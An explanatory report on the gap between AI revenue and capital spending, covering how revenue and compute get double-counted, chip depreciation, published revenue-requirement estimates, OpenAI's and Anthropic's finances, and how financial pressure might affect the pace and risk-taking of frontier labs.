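# How the Gap Between AI Revenue and Capital Spending Shapes the AI Race

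## What is the revenue gap, and why might it matter to the AI race?

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the companies that supply them, are spending far more on chips, data centres and power equipment than AI currently earns. The revenue gap is the difference between what AI earns and what it would have to earn to repay that spending with a return. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2025) used the phrase for a shortfall that the consultancy Bain & Company had forecast, of about $800 billion a year by 2030. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports a later estimate based on past spending. Two Stanford economists, Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, found that six large technology companies have spent nearly $1 trillion more since 2024 than they have taken in from AI. Spending by the five largest cloud companies is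 still rising, from roughly $380 billion in 2025 to an estimated $755 billion in 2026, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*.

Some gap is normal, just as a railway company lays track before it sells a ticket. Cummings expects AI to produce trillions of dollars in profit eventually, but he worries about the timing because much of the spending goes on chips that lose their value after about five years.

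The same money also pays for the most capable AI models, so the gap may matter to more people than shareholders. The companies and divisions that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They need enormous amounts of computing capacity, or "compute". If money runs short, the labs might slow down or take bigger risks.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

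Suppose a business pays $1 for Cursor, a programming tool that runs on other companies' AI models. Cursor passes about 60 cents to a lab such as Anthropic or OpenAI to use its model. The lab passes about 30 cents to a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which owns the machines the model runs on. Each company reports what it received as revenue, so an analyst who adds up the three reports gets $1.90, even though the customer spent only $1.

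These proportions come from a study by the research newsletter Exponential View, summarised in Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*. Counting only what each company keeps (40 cents for Cursor, 30 for the lab and 30 for the cloud company) brings the total back to $1. The same rule applies when a business buys from a lab directly. Exponential View's founder, Azeem Azhar, said in an interview (Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*) that the cloud companies do not report their AI business consistently, so his team had to build financial models of the main labs and cloud businesses to work out how much each passes on.

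By contrast, the cloud company paid Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, before the customer arrived, using its own cash or a loan. The cloud company's 30 cents go toward electricity, loan interest and, gradually, the price of the chips. An analyst who adds Nvidia's sales to the total therefore counts some customers' dollars again, and also counts dollars that no customer has paid yet.

That second amount is large. In the first quarter of 2026, customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI, according to Exponential View figures that the economist Brad DeLong discusses in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. App makers kept about $2.5 billion of it, labs about $5 billion and data-centre operators the other $22.5 billion. In the same quarter, Nvidia took in $81.6 billion and the other chip designers about $15 billion, together more than three times what the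 final customers spent. The chip designers paid about $22 billion of this to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips.

Investors, lenders and the cloud companies' older businesses made up the difference. *Follow the Money*, a page by the investment firm Catalyst, divides the money entering AI from outside into investment and payments by people and businesses that use AI. Only those payments narrow the revenue gap, and they must eventually repay the investment.

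Telling them apart gets harder when a supplier invests in its own customer. Nvidia, OpenAI's main chip supplier, committed $30 billion to OpenAI's February 2026 fundraising, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). When OpenAI spends that money on compute, a cloud company books revenue and Nvidia may book another sale, though nobody outside the industry has bought anything. In a smaller but clearer example, Nvidia agreed in the summer of 2025 to pay $1.3 billion over four years to rent about 10,000 of its own chips from Lambda, a data-centre company that had bought them with loans secured on the chips themselves (Fortune, 2025). Such deals are not necessarily shams, since somebody does use the machines. They are also a separate problem from double counting, because even when the revenue is added up correctly, it can be unclear where the money came from.

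Computing capacity can be double-counted, just as money can. Creative Strategies' *AI Server Demand Is Becoming Three Markets* traces a single cluster of chips. A neocloud, a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips, borrows to buy the cluster. A hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale, contracts for its capacity. A lab then uses that capacity through the hyperscaler. If all three announce the capacity as their own, anyone adding up the announcements will count the same cluster three times.

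Overlaps like these, and differences in what people measure, help explain why published totals vary so widely. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) compared estimates ranging from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. His own count, which removes overlaps and includes only what companies have disclosed, was $63 billion to $73 billion worldwide.

### The financial terms, in one small data centre

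An invented company can illustrate the vocabulary. It buys chips in January, rents them out all year and, for simplicity, pays no tax.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending (capex) | Money spent on long-lived assets | The company pays $60 million for chips |
| Operating cost | Money spent on things the company uses up as it runs | Electricity, staff and rent cost $5 million a year |
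| Depreciation | The yearly accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its assumed useful life | $60 million over six years is $10 million a year |
| Free cash flow | Cash from operations left after capital spending | Customers pay $20 million, so the first year's figure is $20m − $5m − $60m = −$45m |
| Cost of capital | The yearly return that lenders and shareholders require | At 7 percent, $60 million of funding costs $4.2 million in the first year |
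| Annualized revenue (run rate) | Recent revenue scaled up to a full year | Sales of $2.5 million in December become "$30 million a year", though the company booked $20 million |

In its first year, this company makes a profit of $5 million before interest ($20 million of revenue less $5 million of operating cost and $10 million of depreciation), but it ends the year with $45 million less cash. A boom widens this difference between profit and cash flow. Rock and Turner's *Red Teaming The AI Investment Thesis* describes the extreme case, in which a chip seller counts a $30 billion order as revenue immediately, while the buyer records no cost in its profit figures until it switches the chips on. Cash payments are harder to postpone than recorded costs. In the third quarter of 2025, capital spending at the largest American technology firms exceeded their operating earnings for the first time,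 according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog.

The invented company would have $15 million of free cash flow in its second year if it bought nothing more, but real companies seldom go a year without new purchases. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga argue that better chips arrive so quickly that owners must keep replacing old ones, which holds down free cash flow even when revenue grows fast.

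Profit depends heavily on how long the chips are assumed to last. If they last three years instead of six, depreciation doubles to $20 million and the $5 million profit becomes a $5 million loss, even if customers and prices stay the same. Kshirsagar and Chen estimate that AI chips actually last one to three years, not the five or six that companies assume. But the Exponential View study found that some eight-year-old chips still earn good rents, according to Business Engineer.

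A higher cost of capital can also leave the company unable to repay its debt. If it borrowed the whole $60 million and had to repay it in six equal yearly instalments, each would be about $12.6 million at 7 percent interest, which its $15 million of yearly cash would cover. At 15 percent, each would be about $15.9 million, more than the company could pay. Both rates are realistic. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) uses them for two companies that rent the same Nvidia chips to the same customers. On $1 billion of debt, the difference between the rates is worth $80 million a year.

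A cloud company that buys chips records capital spending, while a lab that rents them records an operating cost, so the lab may look as if it has invested little. But the lab has often signed a compute commitment, which is a long-term contract to buy computing capacity. If the contract requires it to pay whether or not it uses the machines, as some may, the lab takes on much the same financial risk as the owner of the chips.

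### Three kinds of competitor

Weak returns on AI do not hurt everyone in the same way, because the companies involved get their money from different places.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, and they have relied on outside money to cover the costs that their revenue does not. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) identifies the gap between revenue and capital needs as the danger for such developers, because revenue can grow quickly and still not justify a company's valuation if its models cost too much to run or become interchangeable with rivals' models. The two companies also cannot easily borrow for data centres on their own credit. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) notes in *Financing the AI Buildout* that neither has a public credit rating, so they get compute through hyperscalers and in effect rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness.

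Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are in a more comfortable position because each can pay for AI out of another profitable business, such as advertising, software or retail. They can run AI divisions at a loss for years if their shareholders tolerate it. But their position has become less comfortable as AI spending has grown. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), an analysis by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes a shift from the firms' own cash toward debt because the sums have become so large. These companies also seldom publish separate accounts for their AI work, so outsiders may not know how wide the gap is inside any one of them.

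Some firms, chiefly neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, only rent out compute. They do not train frontier models, so they take part in the race only as suppliers. They are also heavily in debt and have no other business to fall back on. A drop in the price of compute would hurt them badly but might not harm the labs. A reader commenting on the online essay *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argued that a slump would mostly hurt the clouds and leave compute cheap, because a lab can cut its research spending at short notice, while a data centre needs years of use to pay for itself.

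These categories overlap. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, hosts its models and sells competing ones. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google for more than $1 billion a month, according to Azhar. The people who would lose money in a slump often belong to none of these categories. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that the users of compute, the owners of the buildings and chips, and the investors who bear the financial risk have become separate groups. A lab's managers can therefore make a bet whose losses fall largely on pension funds and private lenders.

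### Race dynamics and the two hypotheses

Race dynamics are the way each developer's speed, spending and caution respond to what its rivals do, or what it expects them to do. Some writers define the idea more narrowly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes developers or states that compete by building and deploying AI rapidly, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". That wording makes harm part of the definition, whereas the broader version also covers a race that eases, for instance because one company's cutbacks give its rivals less reason to hurry.

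There are two main guesses about what the revenue gap does to these dynamics.

The first hypothesis is that weak returns make money scarce and slow the race. If AI revenue disappoints, investors demand a higher return or stop investing, and projects that were worth funding at a required return of 7 percent are no longer worth funding at 15 percent. Companies then order fewer chips, and labs train smaller models or train them later. Bernstein and Cummings expect the early steps because they think investors will probably lose patience, though they do not extend the argument to the labs' research. If the hypothesis is right, borrowing costs should rise before spending falls, and neoclouds and independent labs should cut back well before Alphabet does. The time between major models should also lengthen. A glut of cheap compute from failed data centres would weaken the effect, at least while the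 chips stayed useful.

The second hypothesis is the opposite, that weak returns make companies take larger risks to justify the money they have raised. A lab that has sold shares at a price justified only if it dominates the industry gains little from becoming a decent mid-sized software business. Its owners may prefer a long shot at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, particularly if creditors would bear much of the loss. Economists call this risk-shifting. As its finances worsened, such a lab would sign larger compute commitments, release models earlier and spend less time testing them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a related argument that public companies' need to show progress every quarter leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years.

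Laboratory experiments give the second hypothesis some indirect support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reviews studies of people competing for prizes and reports that participants often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes nearly everything. The effect varies with the setting. Those participants were also behind in a contest, which is different from being short of money, because a lab can lead the field while losing billions.

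Both hypotheses can be true at once. A neocloud might close, an independent lab might stake everything on its next model, and Alphabet might carry on much as before. Both can even be true of a single company, because the first is about pace and the second is about risk. A lab with less money could train fewer models and also test each one less.

Both hypotheses start from financial pressure, so evidence of pressure favours neither. It is more useful to observe what a company does next with the money it still has, though this can also mislead. A lab that signs an enormous compute contract may be gambling, or it may have more demand than its machines can serve, and Azhar describes a market in which capacity is very short. Customer demand would be a much weaker explanation for a lab dropping a planned safety test to release a model before a funding round.

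## How large is the gap, and how is it measured?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their spending for the first nine months at over $515 billion and their combined forecast for the year at $720 billion to $740 billion.

| Company | Spending, third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026, as of January | Forecast for 2026, as of October |
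|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion (the remainder of the total) | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |

The earnings-call statements that Fitzgerald quotes match his figure for Google's spending and his forecasts for Google and Amazon. Only Microsoft has recently cut its forecast, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. These figures do not yet suggest that weak returns are slowing any company's spending.

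Published totals differ partly because analysts include different companies. Van Nieuwerburgh adds Oracle and projects more than $800 billion for 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. Analysts also define spending differently. Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes equipment acquired through finance leases, which work much like loans, while Amazon's own $220 billion forecast is for cash spending.

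### How much of the spending is for AI?

The companies do not consistently separate AI from other capital spending, so analysts have to estimate the split. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65 percent, of the company's third-quarter spending, but that division also runs ordinary websites and databases. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* used a figure of $450 billion for AI, about two-thirds of the $660 billion to $690 billion that the large companies were planning to spend as of February 2026.

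Goldman Sachs's analysts assume a higher share. They expect Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to spend about $1.7 trillion on AI computing in 2026 and 2027, according to *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, a Chinese account of their research by Zhao (赵). That is about 90 percent of the $1.89 trillion in total spending that analysts on average expect from those companies. The share in Goldman's forecast is probably a little lower, because the bank expects more total spending than other analysts do. On these figures, between $490 billion and $650 billion of the four companies' 2026 spending is for AI.

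Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out that the usual total, which counts only these companies, also omits private companies and firms outside the United States, including those in Asia.

### What $730 billion would have to earn

A rough calculation shows how spending turns into a revenue requirement. It assumes that the companies spend $730 billion, the middle of the 2026 forecast, and that all of it is for AI. It also assumes that 60 percent ($438 billion) goes to chips that last five years and 40 percent ($292 billion) to buildings that last twenty, and that investors require a return of 10 percent a year.

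The owners then need a level yearly payment, as on a mortgage, that repays the cost and also pays 10 percent on whatever is still outstanding. For a cost C, a required return r and a life of n years, the formula is:

yearly payment = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This gives about $116 billion a year for the chips ($438 billion × 0.264) and about $34 billion a year for the buildings ($292 billion × 0.117). In total, the companies need about $150 billion a year in cash after operating costs. If operating costs take half of revenue (a 50 percent cash margin), the companies need $300 billion of revenue a year.

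The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below alters one of them and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | $300 billion |
| Chips last six years | $270 billion |
| Chips last three years | $420 billion |
| Investors require 15 percent | $355 billion |
| Operating costs take 30 percent of revenue | $214 billion |
| Only two-thirds of the spending is for AI | $200 billion |

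The split between chips and buildings matters less. Google said servers and networking equipment made up about 65 percent of its technical spending in the third quarter. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* gives nearly the same share for computing equipment worldwide in 2026, $494 billion of $765 billion. Even if the share were 70 percent, the revenue needed would rise only to about $320 billion.

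The example optimistically assumes that every machine earns revenue from the day the company pays for it, and it covers only one year's purchases. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year, by the fifth year they would be paying for five sets of chips and buildings at once and would need about $1.5 trillion of revenue a year. This is the main reason forecasts for 2030 are so much larger than estimates based on one year's budget.

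### The main estimates

In an early and much-quoted calculation, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia found that the industry needed $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its spending at the time, according to Dubach. Dubach put actual revenue at perhaps $50 billion to $100 billion. Spending has since grown so much that the $600 billion figure is mostly of historical interest.

Later estimates come from Bain, the research firm Gartner, Goldman Sachs, and Bernstein and Cummings. Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) and Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* report Bain's two estimates. Hong's *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (2026) covers Gartner's. Bernstein and Cummings present theirs in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026).

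| Estimate | Spending it covers | Revenue required | Revenue to set against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain in 2025, via Bloomberg | Computing power to meet demand in 2030 | $2 trillion in 2030 | $1.2 trillion in 2030 |
| Bain in 2026, via Open Magazine | Computing power to meet demand in 2031 | $6 trillion in 2031 | $1.2–1.8 trillion a year from existing applications |
| Gartner, via Hong | $7.5 trillion worldwide, 2025–2030 | $8.5 trillion in total through 2030, for a 12 percent return | At most $3.6 trillion over the same period |
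| Goldman Sachs, via Zhao | $1.73 trillion by six American companies, 2026–2027 | $1.42 trillion in total over 2028–2030, for a 15 percent return | $1.69 trillion of signed contracts at three of the six |
| Bernstein and Cummings | $1.2 trillion by the same six companies since 2024 | $2.4–3.8 trillion in total over the next six years | $277 billion earned since 2024 |

Some of these figures are yearly and others are totals over several years, so they aren't directly comparable. Bain's $800 billion is a shortfall in one future year, while the "nearly $1 trillion" associated with Bernstein and Cummings has already built up.

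The revenue Bain says is required tripled between its two reports, though the second looks one year further ahead. Its estimate of what existing uses of AI could earn hardly changed. Capital spending is heading for $1.5 trillion a year, according to *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026), so Bain's requirement is roughly four dollars of revenue for each dollar of yearly capital spending. Bain expects the missing revenue to come from products that barely exist today, such as autonomous systems and robots. *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), Bain's own summary, makes the milder claim that higher productivity alone will not justify the investment.

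Gartner's estimate depends on how much of customers' spending goes toward infrastructure. The firm expects sales of AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, but thinks no more than 30 percent will pay for the underlying infrastructure, because app makers and labs keep the rest. These numbers are hard to reconcile as Hong reports them, since 30 percent of $4.4 trillion is only $1.3 trillion. They would fit if the $4.4 trillion were sales in 2030 alone and sales over the whole period came to about $12 trillion. This forecast is separate from Gartner's much-quoted figure of $1.478 trillion for AI spending in 2025, which includes $298 billion of smartphones but only $14 billion of AI models, according to Dubach's study of revenue estimates.

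Goldman's estimate of the revenue required is low for the spending it covers. For each year from 2028 to 2030, Goldman adds the cost of running the data centres to $276 billion of depreciation and about $164 billion of pre-tax profit, to get roughly $470 billion of revenue. Running costs are only about 7 percent of that revenue, compared with half in the example above, because Goldman includes electricity, staff and upkeep but not the cost of developing or selling AI.

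The 15 percent return is also less demanding than it sounds. Zhang (张), in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, explains that Goldman applies it to average spending per year, about $863 billion, rather than to the full $1.73 trillion. This is defensible because the companies will have written off much of the cost by then. But a return of 15 percent a year on the full amount would require about $1.89 trillion of revenue over the three years, the same figure Goldman gives for a 30 percent return on its smaller base.

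Just to break even, the companies would need about $910 billion in AI revenue over the three years, or roughly $300 billion a year. Another Goldman analyst, Ryan Hammond, gave the same yearly figure in a note to clients, according to Jiemian (界面) in *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). Peck reports from Goldman's research that the companies' AI revenue is still below the break-even level, although the bank expects them to earn a return eventually.

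Goldman's optimism rests largely on signed contracts. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google had $1.69 trillion of orders outstanding in mid-2026, and on Goldman's method the three companies need about $1 trillion of revenue over 2028–2030. Prices also look favourable, since Goldman's method requires $11.6 billion a year from each gigawatt of capacity and Morgan Stanley assumes that renting out chips brings in about $22.9 billion. Zhao objects that much of the order book comes from a few AI labs that can pay only while investors keep funding them, and that Goldman leaves out about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments. The labs' orders are therefore weak evidence that the gap will close, because they depend on the same investors whose patience is in question.

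Bernstein and Cummings calculate a gap of about $1 trillion by subtracting $277 billion of revenue from the $1.2 trillion spent since 2024. This overstates the problem because much of the equipment is new and has years of earning ahead of it, but it also understates the problem because the companies must pay for electricity and staff out of the $277 billion before any of it repays the investment. The economists' forward-looking range is more informative. The companies need $2.4 trillion over six years to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match the returns on their existing businesses.

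Peck mistakenly says in her summary of this work that AI revenue has to grow three- or fourfold every year for ten years, which makes the task look impossible. Based on Bernstein and Cummings's figures, AI revenue is roughly $180 billion this year. If that tripled every year, it would pass $390 trillion in the seventh year, several times the world's annual output.

In the original, revenue would have to make one such jump, to between $520 billion and $850 billion next year, or three to four and a half times this year's level. The six-year totals average $400 billion to $630 billion a year, so they do not require a second tripling. The requirement grows if the companies keep building. With forecast spending through 2030 included, the two economists put it at $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion over ten years. The low end is about as much as the six companies earned from all their businesses in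 the past ten years.

A follow-up, *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), discusses a comparison of independent estimates that Callum Williams of The Economist compiled. According to those estimates, AI would need to bring in an extra $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of revenue a year by 2030, five to six times the current level. The comparison must use a much broader count of current revenue, since six times $180 billion is only about $1.1 trillion. The agreement is still some evidence, but the analysts all assume similar spending plans and chip lifetimes, so they would all be wrong together if those changed.

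The timing may matter more than the total for competition among AI developers. Bernstein and Cummings want a large jump in revenue within a year, while Gartner expects a 12 percent return no earlier than the end of 2032. Waiting that long would be much harder for a neocloud or an independent lab than for Alphabet.

### How long do chips keep their value?

All these calculations depend heavily on the assumed life of a chip. In Goldman's calculation, a three-year life would raise yearly depreciation from $276 billion to about $438 billion, eliminating almost all of the $164 billion profit. Kshirsagar and Chen, who expect chips to last one to three years, put the revenue gap higher than Bain's 2025 forecast does.

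Little of the dispute is about when chips break. An owner will keep an old chip running as long as customers pay more to use it than it costs to power and maintain. A chip can meet that condition for years and still never earn back its purchase price. Separately, the useful life that a company assumes in its accounts affects its reported profit but not its cash.

Amazon's accounts contain some of the best evidence for shorter equipment lives. Dubach reports that the company took a $920 million charge in late 2024 for retiring some servers and networking equipment early. In January 2025 it cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of technology, particularly AI, and expected the change to lower that year's operating income by $700 million. Companies rarely choose to report lower profits, so Amazon probably believes the new estimate, but five years is still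 much longer than three.

The investor Michael Burry, known for foreseeing the American mortgage crisis, thinks the problem is much bigger and estimates that the large cloud companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Dubach does not know whether that number is right but agrees that the companies will understate depreciation, partly because Nvidia now releases a new chip design every year instead of every two. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the older Hopper chips, once their replacement was shipping, "You couldn't give Hoppers away." His remark is weak evidence because he was selling the replacement at the time.

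Falling prices are a better argument that old chips will earn less. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by a median factor of 50 per year. If customers pay far less for the same work, an old chip doing that work should earn less. But some of the fall comes from better software, which also lets old chips do more work.

Amazon told investors in mid-2026 that its servers and networking equipment break even after about three years and last five or six, according to Zhang. Amazon expects its buildings to last more than thirty years and house five or six generations of servers. Google still assumes its servers last six years. Both companies benefit from assuming long lives, but the rental market offers some support for the assumption, since the Exponential View study found that eight-year-old chips still earned good rents.

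Amazon's claim also shows how much an owner's profit depends on the last few years of a chip's life. Suppose a server brings in the same cash every year and repays its cost after exactly three years. If it becomes worthless then, the owner has earned nothing. A fourth year of use raises the return to about 13 percent a year, and a fifth raises it to about 20 percent. Nearly all the profit therefore comes from years that most of today's AI chips have not reached.

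A three-year chip life looks too pessimistic for the current market, where old chips are still in demand. But compute is scarce now, and chips bought in 2026 will not be five years old until 2031. If AI revenue disappoints before then, rents will probably fall and owners will retire chips sooner, so they would need more revenue when it is already falling short.

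## What do the leading labs earn, and what would their valuations require?

Much of the revenue that might repay the owners of those chips goes first to two frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that their combined annualized revenue was about $105 billion in August 2026, in a generative AI market approaching $200 billion a year. OpenAI had the higher revenue until this year, but Anthropic now has more revenue and much smaller losses.

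| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Booked revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Nearly $4.6 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Over $8 billion |
| Compute spending, 2025 | About $17 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Annualized revenue, end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Booked revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
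| Compute spending, 2026 | About $50 billion (full year) | $18.8 billion (nine months) |
| Cash flow, 2026 | −$45 billion (forecast, full year) | +$6.6 billion from operations (nine months) |
| Latest annualized revenue | About $50 billion (November) | $81 billion (October) |

Anthropic's 2026 results come from the prospectus for its share offering, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and the research firm Sacra summarise. Its 2025 results come from press reports on an earlier draft, collected by Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*

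OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. The journalist Ed Zitron published its 2025 accounts and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The latest operating loss comes from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, and the cash forecast comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue is an estimate based on 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese article that puts Anthropic's revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's. The compute figures come from testimony by OpenAI's president, who expected the company to spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

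The table leaves out net losses because they mostly reflect changes in the labs' value. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but $21.9 billion of it was a non-cash charge, mainly on notes that investors can convert into shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss.

Anthropic's operating results are close to break-even. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. The company blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic earned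 $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter, down from $2.08 in the second but up from roughly 70 cents in late 2025.

OpenAI, by contrast, spent about $23.5 billion in the third quarter to earn $10 billion. It burned $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter, so the forecast for the year implies it will burn more than $41 billion in the other three quarters. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is all cash, OpenAI could continue at this year's rate for almost three years without raising more.

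### Annualized revenue and cloud sales

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, but it booked only about $4.6 billion for the year because the annualized figure was lower for most of that time.

Annual revenue estimates also depend on the period chosen, since a company can extrapolate from a quarter, a month or even one day. OpenAI's advertising revenue supposedly rose from $2 billion a year to $3 billion in under a month, but the second figure was based on sales on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days in the United States. OpenAI calculates its overall figure by adding its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to Landymore. The company would not explain its method to Forlini.

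Even so, the $50 billion figure looks credible. Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion implies an average annual rate of $40 billion over the quarter. Because revenue was growing about 50 percent a quarter, the annual rate at the end of September should have been close to $49 billion.

Cloud sales make the two labs' revenues harder to compare. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic is the seller of record and books the full price, as DeLong explains. It counts Amazon's fee as a cost. OpenAI books only the share the cloud company passes on to it.

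Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 revenue through cloud marketplaces, which kept about 16 percent of those sales. Subtracting their fees would reduce its revenue by less than 8 percent. If the same proportions held in the third quarter of 2026, its revenue would fall from $17 billion to about $15.7 billion, still more than one and a half times OpenAI's.

If Anthropic counted only 20 percent of its cloud sales, its third-quarter revenue would be about $10.6 billion, and almost all of its lead would disappear. OpenAI used to receive 20 percent of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, and since April 2026 it has received nothing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Applying the 20 percent share to Anthropic seems too harsh, since Anthropic keeps about 84 percent of its cloud sales. Counting less of those sales also doesn't change the operating loss, because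 it lowers revenue and costs by the same amount.

### OpenAI's revenue stall

The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and about 20 percent below what the company had expected. OpenAI had reportedly hoped to reach $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. Steady growth toward that target would have brought it to about $62.5 billion by the end of November, which is consistent with the reported shortfall.

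The Journal's sources partly blame the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Sales on OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, support this explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9 percent of spending there in the week to December 3, while GPT-6 Astra had 23.9 percent at the same point after its September release.

But GPT-6.2 came out on November 17, so it cannot explain October's flat revenue. Competition fits the timing better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 nineteen days after GPT-6 Astra, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon in mid-October at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price.

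Two months of flat revenue make OpenAI's plans much harder to meet, though that is a short period and the company says its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. OpenAI forecasts 2027 revenue of $105 billion, triple this year's, and another $40 billion of cash burn. To book $105 billion starting from an annualized rate of $50 billion, it would need to reach a rate of about $190 billion by the end of 2027, assuming a constant percentage growth rate. If the rate stayed at $50 billion, it would miss the forecast by more than half.

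### Commitments to buy compute

Anthropic's small losses do not include the future compute it has committed to buy. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That figure excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

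The burden depends on when the payments fall due. Spread evenly over twenty years, roughly the period Rijo gives, $895 billion is about $45 billion a year. That is only slightly more than Anthropic's current compute spending, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at close to $40 billion annualized. But the payments may be less even. After reading the first public version of the prospectus, Williams (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

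Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined $630 billion of Anthropic's contracts and found that the company must pay 70 percent of the total, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, so they can leave more easily than Anthropic can exit its own commitments. In 2025, two customers each supplied 12 percent of its revenue.

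Even so, avoiding long contracts would also be expensive, as the third quarter's bill for short-term compute shows. Anthropic also has large reserves. It has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

OpenAI has also made large commitments, including a roughly $300 billion contract with Oracle. According to Peterson, the Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI had forecast $856 billion of compute spending and a total cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026–2030.

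### Does each model pay for itself?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, have both argued that the labs' losses hide a profitable business. Each model earns back its own cost, they say, but the lab loses money because it is already paying for a much more expensive successor. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, quotes an example from Amodei:

| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
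|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each model in the example earns twice what it cost to train, but the company's losses grow because training costs rise tenfold every year. The example leaves out the cost of running the models for customers.

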